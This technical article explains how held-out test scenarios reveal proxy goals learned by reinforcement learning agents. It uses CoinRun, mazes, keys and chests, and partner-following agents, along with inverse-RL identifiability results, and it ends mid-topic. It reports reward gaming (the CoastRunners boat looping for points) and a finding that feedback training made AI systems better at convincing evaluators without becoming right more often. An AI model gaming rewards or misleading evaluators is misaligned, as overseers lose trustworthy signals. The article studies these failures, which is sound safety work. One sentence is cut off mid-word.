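# Held-out scenario testing for proxy goals in reinforcement learning agents

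## Proxy goals and why training reward does not reveal them

Held-out scenario testing is a method for finding out what goal a reinforcement learning agent has learned to pursue. The tester places a trained agent in a situation that never came up in training, where the intended goal and a suspected proxy goal call for different behaviour, and observes which goal the agent follows. The test is useful because an agent can collect all the reward available in training while pursuing the proxy goal, and its training scores then look the same as if it had learned the intended goal.

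Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to favour actions that led to more reward.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a small video game that illustrates the remaining terms. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives reward. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the character reaches the coin, hits an obstacle and dies, or uses up its 1,000 time steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with each reward reduced slightly for every step of delay.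 If the coin is worth 10 and each step multiplies that value by 0.999, a coin reached after 200 steps contributes $10 \times 0.999^{200}$, or about 8.2. A *level* is one layout of the game, which a generator builds from a seed number. The *training distribution* is the mix of levels that the agent plays in training.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to dodge the enemies, clear the obstacles and reach the coin.

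For the test levels, the researchers changed only the coin's position, placing it at a random spot that the character could reach. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, where there was now nothing to collect. It sometimes touched the coin on its way past, so the experiment needs a baseline for accidental hits. The behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds.

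Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated this result in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a different training algorithm and a network that, unlike the original, had memory, so the result is not specific to one code base. They averaged over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

### What the return leaves open

A policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end follow nearly the same path on a training level and collect the same 10 points at the same moment, so their returns are equal. The training algorithm gets information about what the designers want only from the reward, so it has no basis for favouring the first policy.

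"Reach the right-hand end" is here a *proxy goal*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal relative to the *intended goal*, the one the designers have in mind. The two goals make similar behaviour optimal in most training situations but radically different behaviour optimal in some new ones. In CoinRun, they are connected by a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature (being at the right-hand end) and the reward that holds in the training levels but not in general. A decision rule that relies on such a link is a *shortcut*. Image classifiers use shortcuts too. Shah and colleagues describe one that learned to separate wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and then labelled anything with snow in it a wolf.

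The general problem is *underspecification*, in which several different solutions fit the training data equally well, so training does not determine which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. They distinguish it from cases where a model must use a spurious feature to get the best training score. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried some of the doctors' own judgement, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. In CoinRun, by contrast, a policy that goes for the coin gets the maximum training reward, so the reward does not push the agent away from the intended goal or towards it.

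D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained identically except for the random seed could perform similarly on ordinary test data but very differently on tests that probed what they had learned. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, all went wrong in the same way. Both results are compatible with underspecification, in which the training data do not determine which solution a model learns. In some systems the solution depends on chance, and in others the network and training algorithm consistently favour certain solutions, a tendency researchers call *inductive bias*.

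This literature uses the word "goal" in a weak sense. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view it as performing that task well there. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it. It also allows several goals to fit the same behaviour, as happens in training.

### Three different failures

An agent may fail in a new situation because it learned a proxy goal or because its skills stop working there. In the first case, called *goal misgeneralization*, the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. The second is a *capability failure*, which Langosco and colleagues illustrate in the slides for their conference talk by altering the contrast of the image a CoinRun agent receives.

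Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it doesn't know at the start. In training, a partner bot often showed it the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. The agent had kept its skills but scored well below the 0 or 1 that it would usually have earned by standing still or moving at random. This is the main reason researchers treat goal misgeneralization as the more worrying of the two. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*,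 add a practical reason for distinguishing the two failures. If an agent plans with an accurate model of the world and a skewed model of what is valuable, improving its model of the world makes it better at reaching the wrong goal.

A *misspecified reward* is a different fault, in which the designers' scoring rule is wrong from the start. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score comes from hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on that score found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The same fault can arise when the reward comes from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment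 in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misspecified reward from goal misgeneralization by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The boat scores high, while the CoinRun agent scores low when the coin is moved, because its reward was correct but it is pursuing a different goal. The boat's designers could have caught their problem by watching it play during training, but watching CoinRun's training episodes would not have revealed the agent's problem, however many were watched.

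This check works less well when the reward is human judgement than when it is code that anyone can run on a new situation. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice in response to a question about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization. If training had contained few harmful questions, the goal "give an informative answer" would have earned as much reward as the intended goal. But raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded that answer, in which case the reward itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur in the same system.

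The border with capability failure is not perfectly sharp either. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent act in a goal-directed way and get low reward, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, they never say formally what counts as low. Shah and colleagues add a requirement: the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. This seems right to me

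asure, since an agent that cannot reach the moved coin reveals nothing about its goal by missing it.

### When a proxy can take over

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that they consider necessary for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
2. Some proxy goal goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new situation.

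Without varied training, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves that fit the training levels but fail elsewhere, which is a capability failure. The proxy must also correlate with the reward in training, because an agent pursuing it would not have scored well otherwise. Both conditions are weak, since almost every practical task needs varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies. An agent that meets both might still learn the intended goal, so its inductive bias must also favor the proxy.

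Langosco and colleagues give two reasons to expect that an agent will often learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. A proxy may depend on features that are simpler or easier for the network to learn. In an earlier write-up of the CoinRun work, Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe "move right" as a proxy that is simple in terms of the agent's actions and doesn't require it to recognize a coin. A proxy may also be denser, meaning that the agent makes progress towards it more often. In another of their games, the agent gets reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so gathering keys was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. The researchers compare this to human evolution, which selected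 for descendants but produced people who care about food and love.

These reasons are plausible, but they don't yet predict much, because it is hard to say beforehand which feature will be simple for a network to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, choosing by colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger set of maze experiments with objects of various colours and shapes. They found that shape tended to matter more than colour, so finding out what a particular agent learned requires testing that agent.

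### Why fresh levels do not help

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test on data kept out of training. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun for this purpose. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an effectively unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on. This is a good test of whether an agent has learned to play or merely memorized layouts.

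Testing on fresh levels cannot expose the proxy goal, though. The training and test levels come from the same generator, so a new seed rearranges the obstacles but leaves the coin at the far right, however many levels are tested. A high score on fresh levels is evidence that the first of the two conditions holds, so it is closer to a prerequisite for goal misgeneralization than to an argument against it.

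Rare exceptions in the training distribution may not change this. Suppose that one level in a thousand had its coin elsewhere. A policy that always ran to the end would lose at most a tenth of a percent of the attainable return, which is easy to miss in an average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of levels that separate the goals is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still count as a successful result of training. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, however, the agents went for the moved coin far more reliably.

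That 2 percent achieved what the large number of levels had not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also observes that generating diverse levels does not prevent misalignment in CoinRun and similar games. The levels have to vary in the feature that serves as a proxy for the goal. The replication by Shah and colleagues is good evidence for this because they tested all their agents on levels that were absent from training. An agent trained with the coin always at the end ignored it when it was in the middle, but one trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

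"Held-out" therefore has a stricter sense in this kind of testing than in ordinary machine learning. A *held-out scenario* is a situation that the designers kept out of training and in which the suspected correlation no longer holds. The test levels are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they come from a different range or mix of situations than the training levels. A new seed is not enough, and neither is an arbitrary change, since new background colours would leave the coin where it was. The tester needs some idea of which feature, constant throughout training, the agent may have come to rely on. Shah and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty because there are always many such features and nobody can list them all in advance.

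## Which scenarios can tell two goals apart

A tester who suspects a particular proxy goal still has to find levels that would expose it. In many levels an agent can follow the proxy and earn the full reward, so a high score there is no evidence about its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formally define which levels can distinguish the two goals.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

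An environment here is a fixed set of rules with some parameters left open, such as the position of the walls in a maze. Each choice of parameters, written $\theta$, is a level. A goal is a reward function, so one can score the same level under different goals. $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the reward function $R$. Below, $R$ is the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy.

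A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the intended goal:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi';\theta)$$

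With $C = 0$, every level falls into one of the two groups. A larger $C$ picks out the levels where following the proxy can substantially reduce performance on the true goal, and leaves some levels with smaller reductions in neither group.

The paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". The word "possibly" is there because several policies can be equally good for the proxy, and the definition requires only one of them to do badly on the intended goal. The agent under test may have learned one of the others.

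### A worked maze

One of the paper's environments is a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The proxy goal gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse enters the top-left corner, where the cheese usually lies in training. If the shortest path to the cheese has $d$ steps and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the best possible return under the intended goal is $\gamma^{d-1}$.

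In this example, the mouse starts in the central square of a 7-by-7 maze without inner walls, six steps from the corner. The discount factor is 0.9. In the first level, the cheese is in the corner. In the second, it is three steps from the mouse in roughly the opposite direction, so it is nine steps from the corner. The table gives the returns of three policies.

| Policy | Cheese in the corner, either goal | Cheese elsewhere, intended goal | Cheese elsewhere, proxy goal |
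|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the cheese | $0.9^5 = 0.59$ | $0.9^2 = 0.81$ | 0 |
| Go to the corner and stay | $0.9^5 = 0.59$ | 0 | $0.9^5 = 0.59$ |
| Go to the corner, then to the cheese | $0.9^5 = 0.59$ | $0.9^{14} = 0.23$ | $0.9^5 = 0.59$ |

The first level is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese. In the second level, both corner-seeking policies are optimal under the proxy goal, but one loses 0.81 of return and the other loses 0.58. This level is therefore $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.81.

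With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the mouse that visits the corner before the cheese would earn a return of 0.986, while the mouse that goes straight to the cheese would earn 0.998. A tester who looked only at returns could easily miss that difference, so it is worth recording the route as well.

Moving the cheese does not always produce a useful level. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns 0 and the level is non-distinguishing. If the shortest path to the cheese takes 40 steps, the best return is $0.9^{39}$, or about 0.016, so a policy that ignores the cheese earns only about 0.016 less than the best policy.

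A level can count as distinguishing even if an agent that pursues the proxy would pass it. If the cheese blocks the only corridor to the corner, no policy can reach the corner, because the episode ends at the cheese. All policies are then equally good for the proxy, including those that avoid the cheese, so the level meets the definition. But a mouse that heads for the corner will run into the cheese and collect the full return. The definition guarantees only that some policy optimal for the proxy would fail in the level, while a tester needs a level where the agent being tested would fail. In the maze, that means leaving the corner open and placing the cheese nearby, off the route to the corner.

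The classification also depends on which two goals the tester is comparing. Langosco and colleagues point out that their CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than for the right-hand end itself. Moving the coin distinguishes both goals from the intended one of reaching the coin, but not from each other.

### How a proxy survives training and ordinary tests

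Theorem 1 in the paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows how a proxy can survive training. Let $\alpha$ be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their larger share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so any policy whose average training return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best counts as a possible result. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then in deployment at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return for the intended goal.

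The proof constructs this policy. The agent can see which level it is in, so the proof is free to choose its behaviour level by level:

1. In every C-distinguishing level, the policy follows a course that is best for the proxy and more than $C$ short for the intended goal. The definition ensures that one exists.
2. In every other level, it follows any course that is best for the proxy. In non-distinguishing levels, that course is also best for the intended goal.
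3. In training, the policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others. Its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$.
4. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels, so its average loss exceeds $\beta C$.

Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01 and deployment consists entirely of levels like the second maze, with $C = 0.8$. The constructed policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem does not establish how often training produces such a policy. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training went wrong in two of three environments until about a tenth of the levels were distinguishing. A second theorem shows that an idealized form of training on high-regret levels would prevent the problem.

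Ordinary test sets have the same weakness. If 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, a test of 200 levels has about a 13 percent chance ($0.99^{200}$) of containing none. If only 0.1 percent are distinguishing, the chance is 82 percent.

Even when a test includes such levels, they have little effect on the mean return. If they make up 1 percent of all levels, a test of 200 contains two on average, and scoring 0 on both lowers the mean by at most 0.01. If returns vary between levels with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 200 levels has a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than the loss. A much bigger test would reduce this noise, but the tester could still mistake a 1 percent shortfall for ordinary imperfection. Twenty levels like the second maze would be far more informative, since a mouse that stays in the corner would score 0 on all of them instead of 0.81.

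### What behaviour can reveal about a goal

The older field of *inverse reinforcement learning* studies how to infer a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that acts well by it. The agent is usually a human expert whose aims a machine should learn, but the same reasoning applies to a trained agent whose goal a tester wants to know. Researchers have long known that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues present goal misgeneralization as a similar problem.

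*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh call the first *representational unidentifiability*. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, never changes the best policy. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore describe the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and no experiment can or needs to tell them apart. This category also includes an agent that values all states equally. Any behaviour is optimal for such an agent, so no observation can rule out that goal.

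The second source is *experimental unidentifiability*, in which two different goals produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Either only x is rewarding, or a second square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip to x. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that maze. The agent's behaviour in a second maze, with different walls, shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

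That last observation also puts a lower bound on how much the agent values y relative to x. If the agent stays at y once it gets there, and its discount factor is 0.9, then y must be worth at least $0.9^7$ (about 48 percent) of what x is worth. This helps in testing for proxy goals because an agent may value both the coin and the end of the level. Varying the distance to each across levels can show how much it values one relative to the other, which a single level cannot.

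The choice of environments determines how much of the experimental ambiguity a tester can remove. Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by elimination, offering the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which gives the value of the state. Each round halves the remaining uncertainty, so the number of environments grows with the logarithm of $d/\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

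Real testers have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who can only put up walls. In a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward stayed above 5, even for the best of many mazes and settings. The largest error was 0.97 after 25 randomly generated mazes, and 0.27 when an algorithm chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

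### Why one environment is not enough

Later work explains more exactly what a single environment leaves open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose every action with some probability and favour the better ones. Suppose that an observer knows these probabilities, $\pi(a|s)$, perfectly for every state $s$ and action $a$. The reward functions that fit them are

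$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is, $s'$ is the next state, and $v(s)$ is the total future value the agent expects from state $s$. Because $v$ can be any function, the agent's action probabilities don't fully determine its reward function. In a maze with 49 states and 5 actions, the reward function consists of 245 numbers, but the probabilities give only 196 independent constraints, which leaves 49 undetermined.

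Behaviour in one environment does not show whether an agent values a state for itself or for what it leads to. For example, while keys are scarce, it makes sense for the keys-and-chests agent from the previous section to gather them whether it wants keys or chests. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in a second, sufficiently different environment, or with a second discount factor, can determine the reward up to an added constant. This result is stronger than Amin and Singh's because it also determines the scale, but it needs a stronger assumption, that the agent's action probabilities follow a specific formula. A trained network outputs action probabilities, but they need not follow that formula.

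Richer data from the same environment would not solve the problem. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable for several types of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. Some ambiguity can remain even with infinite data. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a second environment allows differences between courses of action that the first cannot produce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first but conflicts with feedback from the second.

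In CoinRun, suppose the agent's goal gives weight $w_1$ to getting the coin and $w_2$ to reaching the right-hand end. In training, an attempt achieves either both, for a score of $w_1 + w_2$, or neither, for a score of 0. Only the sum of the weights affects these scores, so a goal that rewards only the coin ranks all training attempts exactly as a goal that rewards only the end does. Once the coin has been moved, an attempt can achieve one without the other, and the agent's choice shows which weight is larger.

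The most pessimistic result is a lemma in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It applies to data that depend only on an action's average reward over the states it may lead to. For any true reward function, there is another that produces the same data in training but can take any value wherever actions have different consequences in deployment. This is a worst case over all mathematically possible reward functions, most of which are contrived. A tester usually has a short list of plausible proxies and needs only levels that distinguish between them. But the lemma does mean that, without such a list or some other assumption, training behaviour guarantees nothing about behaviour in a changed environment.

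All of these results assume that the agent has one fixed reward function and pursues it competently everywhere. A network that gets lost when its view is upside down violates the second assumption, and anyone who naively inferred its reward function from its behavior would mistake its errors for a strange preference.

### Choosing informative environments

Several methods choose environments for what they would reveal about an agent's goal. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a range of reward functions that fit the behaviour seen so far, each weighted by its probability. For each candidate environment, they find the policy with the lowest average regret over these reward functions. They then pick the environment where that policy's average regret is highest, because not knowing the goal would reduce performance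 most there.

One experiment tested this in mazes with three goal squares and strips of lava. In any fixed maze, an expert walks to the nearest goal, so watching it repeatedly gives no information about the other two. With the chosen mazes, the method located all three goals after three rounds of two demonstrations each. It did not do so with the fixed maze or with randomly generated mazes, some of which were impossible to solve.

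Larian and colleagues instead choose environments by how many new constraints each one places on the reward. In small grid worlds with demonstrations as feedback, their method used 4.3 environments on average, and the rewards it inferred led to optimal behaviour in held-out environments. Spreading feedback at random over the available environments used slightly more of them, 5.2 on average, and gave worse results. Because the two numbers were similar, the advantage came from which environments the method chose.

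*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds guarantees about how fast such a method learns. In its maze experiments, choosing the most informative maze each time achieved as much with 20 demonstrations as working through the mazes in turn did with 100. Needing fewer demonstrations matters most when a human has to give them. Testers can easily run a trained agent through thousands of levels, so they can tolerate some uninformative ones.

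Villin and colleagues' method often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed unsolvable mazes as uninformative, but Villin and colleagues model an expert that moves at random when it has nothing to gain. If the expert wanders evenly over the squares it can reach, none of those squares is worth more to it than the others. Similarly, a level with the cheese walled off is non-distinguishing because every policy earns 0, but a mouse that goes straight to the corner in one such level after another gives fairly good evidence of a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues designed their definition to identify levels where training would discourage the proxy, so it excludes some levels that are informative only to someone watching the agent's route.

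Villin and colleagues also prove that more demonstrations can reduce only part of the error in a new environment. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments. For example, if all of a tester's CoinRun levels have the coin at the far right, more demonstrations on those levels can't show whether the goal is "get the coin" or "reach the end".

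## Building scenarios that break a correlation

Choosing well among environments helps only if at least one of them breaks the suspected correlation. In most published tests a researcher built that environment by hand, usually by changing one thing about the training environment. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the features that accompany the reward in training. If the cheese in a maze always lies in the top-right corner, reaching the cheese goes together with reaching that corner.
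2. State the rival goals precisely enough to predict what the agent will do. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" each imply a route through any given maze.
3. Choose an edit after which the goals demand different actions, such as moving the cheese to the bottom left.
4. Hold everything else fixed. The walls should come from the same generator, the graphics and controls should stay the same, and the new task should be about as hard as the old one.

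The hardest part is listing the conditions that stayed constant during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the user always met friends in restaurants. It might have learned "book a restaurant" instead of "arrange the kind of meeting the user prefers". A simple edit to the scenario, making the user prefer video calls, would separate the two goals, but few designers in 2019 would have put "there is no pandemic" on their list.

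### Moving the target

Maze is a video game from Procgen, the collection of generated games that includes CoinRun. The player is a mouse, and the cheese is normally placed at random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a version with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and ran to the corner.

Restricting the training environment and testing in the original game is easier than inventing a new environment, because the original is known to be playable and an agent trained on it provides a natural comparison. With a new environment, the tester has to establish playability and a comparison separately.

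Langosco and colleagues also loosened the restriction gradually, placing the cheese at random within a top-right region whose size they varied from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner no longer predicted the cheese's exact position. A likely reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner gets close to the cheese anyway, so training barely penalizes the habit. A tester should therefore move the target a long way, because shifting the cheese only two squares would produce many mazes in which both goals call for nearly the same route.

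### Splitting features that came together

When the target has a fixed place in training, its position is an obvious proxy. Langosco and colleagues removed this proxy in their yellow line experiment by placing the line at a random location. The agent could then recognize the target only by its appearance, which still combined colour and shape.

The test separated these by offering a yellow gem and a red line, again at random locations. The agent sometimes got stuck in a corner. It preferred the gem in 89 percent of cases (n = 102), excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. With a sample that size, chance alone could shift the figure by about six percentage points either way.

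In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt the experiment in a simpler maze. The first agent they trained showed the same preference, though they later traced much of it to the agent receiving its image as separate red, green and blue channels. While rebuilding the experiment, they also found several flaws in the original test, which are described below.

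### Changing the proportions

A proxy can coincide with the intended goal, or it can be a means to that goal that happens to be scarce in training. In the keys-and-chests maze, keys are the scarce means, and only opening chests earns reward. Barnett suggested the maze in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues made it by adapting Heist, another Procgen game.

The edit reverses the ratio of chests to keys, which is two to one in training. Suppose a training level has four keys and eight chests. The agent can open at most four chests, one with each key, and it will come across plenty of chests while looking for keys, so both goals call for gathering keys. In a test level with eight keys and four chests, it can still open only four chests, so the last four keys it collects are no use for this. An agent whose goal is to open chests should stop after four keys, while one whose goal is to collect keys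 should carry on.

The trained agent kept collecting keys. Occasionally it went after keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. This behavior is strong evidence against "open chests" as a description of its goal, and it is better evidence than the return. Average return was much lower in the test levels than in training, but the maximum possible return may differ between the two kinds of level, so the drop alone does not measure how much worse the agent performed.

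A language model can show a bias towards keys in a game it has never trained on. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B small grids in text form and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. About 97 percent of its moves were optimal, so the key was more a mild distraction than a competing goal in this test.

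Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. That conjecture is harder to verify than the correlation in the keys-and-chests maze, where the experimenters set the proportions of keys and chests.

Shah and colleagues changed a count instead of a ratio when they tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Their prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as $j + o - 6$, first asking the user for the value of each unknown. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher behaved correctly when given one or three unknowns, but when given none, it asked a redundant question, such as "What's 6?" for $6 + 2$, before giving the answer. The rule "ask at least one question, then answer" fits all ten samples as well as the intended rule does. No reinforcement learning took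 place, since the samples were only in the prompt, but changing the count breaks the correlation in the same way. The cases with one and three unknowns serve as a control because they show that Gopher could handle numbers of unknowns that were not in the samples.

### Changing the partner or the length of the episode

What correlates with the reward may also be another actor. Shah and colleagues found such a case in an existing system, which another team had built to study how agents learn from each other. The agent follows a partner through a world of coloured spheres. In training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through an episode, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order of the spheres for the rest of the episode. The agent received no reward specifically for following, although a secondary training objective had the network predict the partner's position.

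The goals "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" lead to the same behavior when the partner is an expert. They also do so at first when the partner is an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, because an agent that doesn't know the order has good reason to follow. After the first penalty, an agent with the intended goal should start exploring for itself, while an agent with the goal of following the partner should keep following.

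The researchers also stopped the partner from vanishing in the test, which alone might have kept the agent following for longer than it ever had in training. They therefore ran the test with an expert partner and a randomly moving one as well, with 100 runs for each partner. The expert and the anti-expert both stayed throughout, so the difference between the agents' scores with these two partners comes from the order in which the partner visited the spheres.

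In another test, Shah and colleagues kept the same rules and objects but let the game run longer. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield instead. Shields earn no points, so the best policy is to collect them while monsters remain and concentrate on apples afterwards.

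Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present throughout, so an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have done well. Test episodes lasted 200 steps, and in many of them agents had time to destroy all the monsters. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It still collected some apples, so its goal lay somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended one.

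Shah and colleagues trained another group of agents on 100-step episodes and tested them, like the others, for 200 steps. These agents had already experienced a grid without monsters during training, and they behaved almost exactly like the agents trained on 200-step episodes. This rules out the explanation that any agent would behave oddly once an episode ran past its training length, and makes the test one of the best controlled in the paper. The test also rests on several training runs, ten for each episode length, from which the researchers dropped the best and the worst.

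An agent can also cause the change by getting better at its task. In a third grid, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. It learns continuously, without separate training and test phases. While the agent was unskilled, faster chopping always increased its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" fitted its experience as well as "chop sustainably". Then it became skilled enough to clear the grid, and its reward fell to almost nothing for a long time.

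A tester need not wait for that to happen. Shah and colleagues took copies of the policy at different stages and ran each in grids where the number of trees stayed at $n$, because every felled tree reappeared at once. They scored its eagerness to chop as

$$a_n = \frac{\rho_n - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}{\rho_n^{\text{greedy}} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}$$

where $\rho_n$ is the policy's return and the other two returns belong to a policy that moves at random and one that always goes for trees. A score of 0 means random behaviour and a score of 1 means all-out chopping. Around the time of the collapse, the policy still went after trees when only one to three were left. Much later in training, its score was near 0 for up to six trees and rose sharply from seven. Setting the number of trees directly thus reveals how the agent treats scarcity, without the delay and without confusing its choice with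 the state of the forest that its earlier choices produced.

### Paired prompts for language-model agents

In a text-based task, a tester can write two prompts that differ only by a very small edit, so that one contains a suspected cue and the other does not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used such pairs to study a language model that can call two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter.

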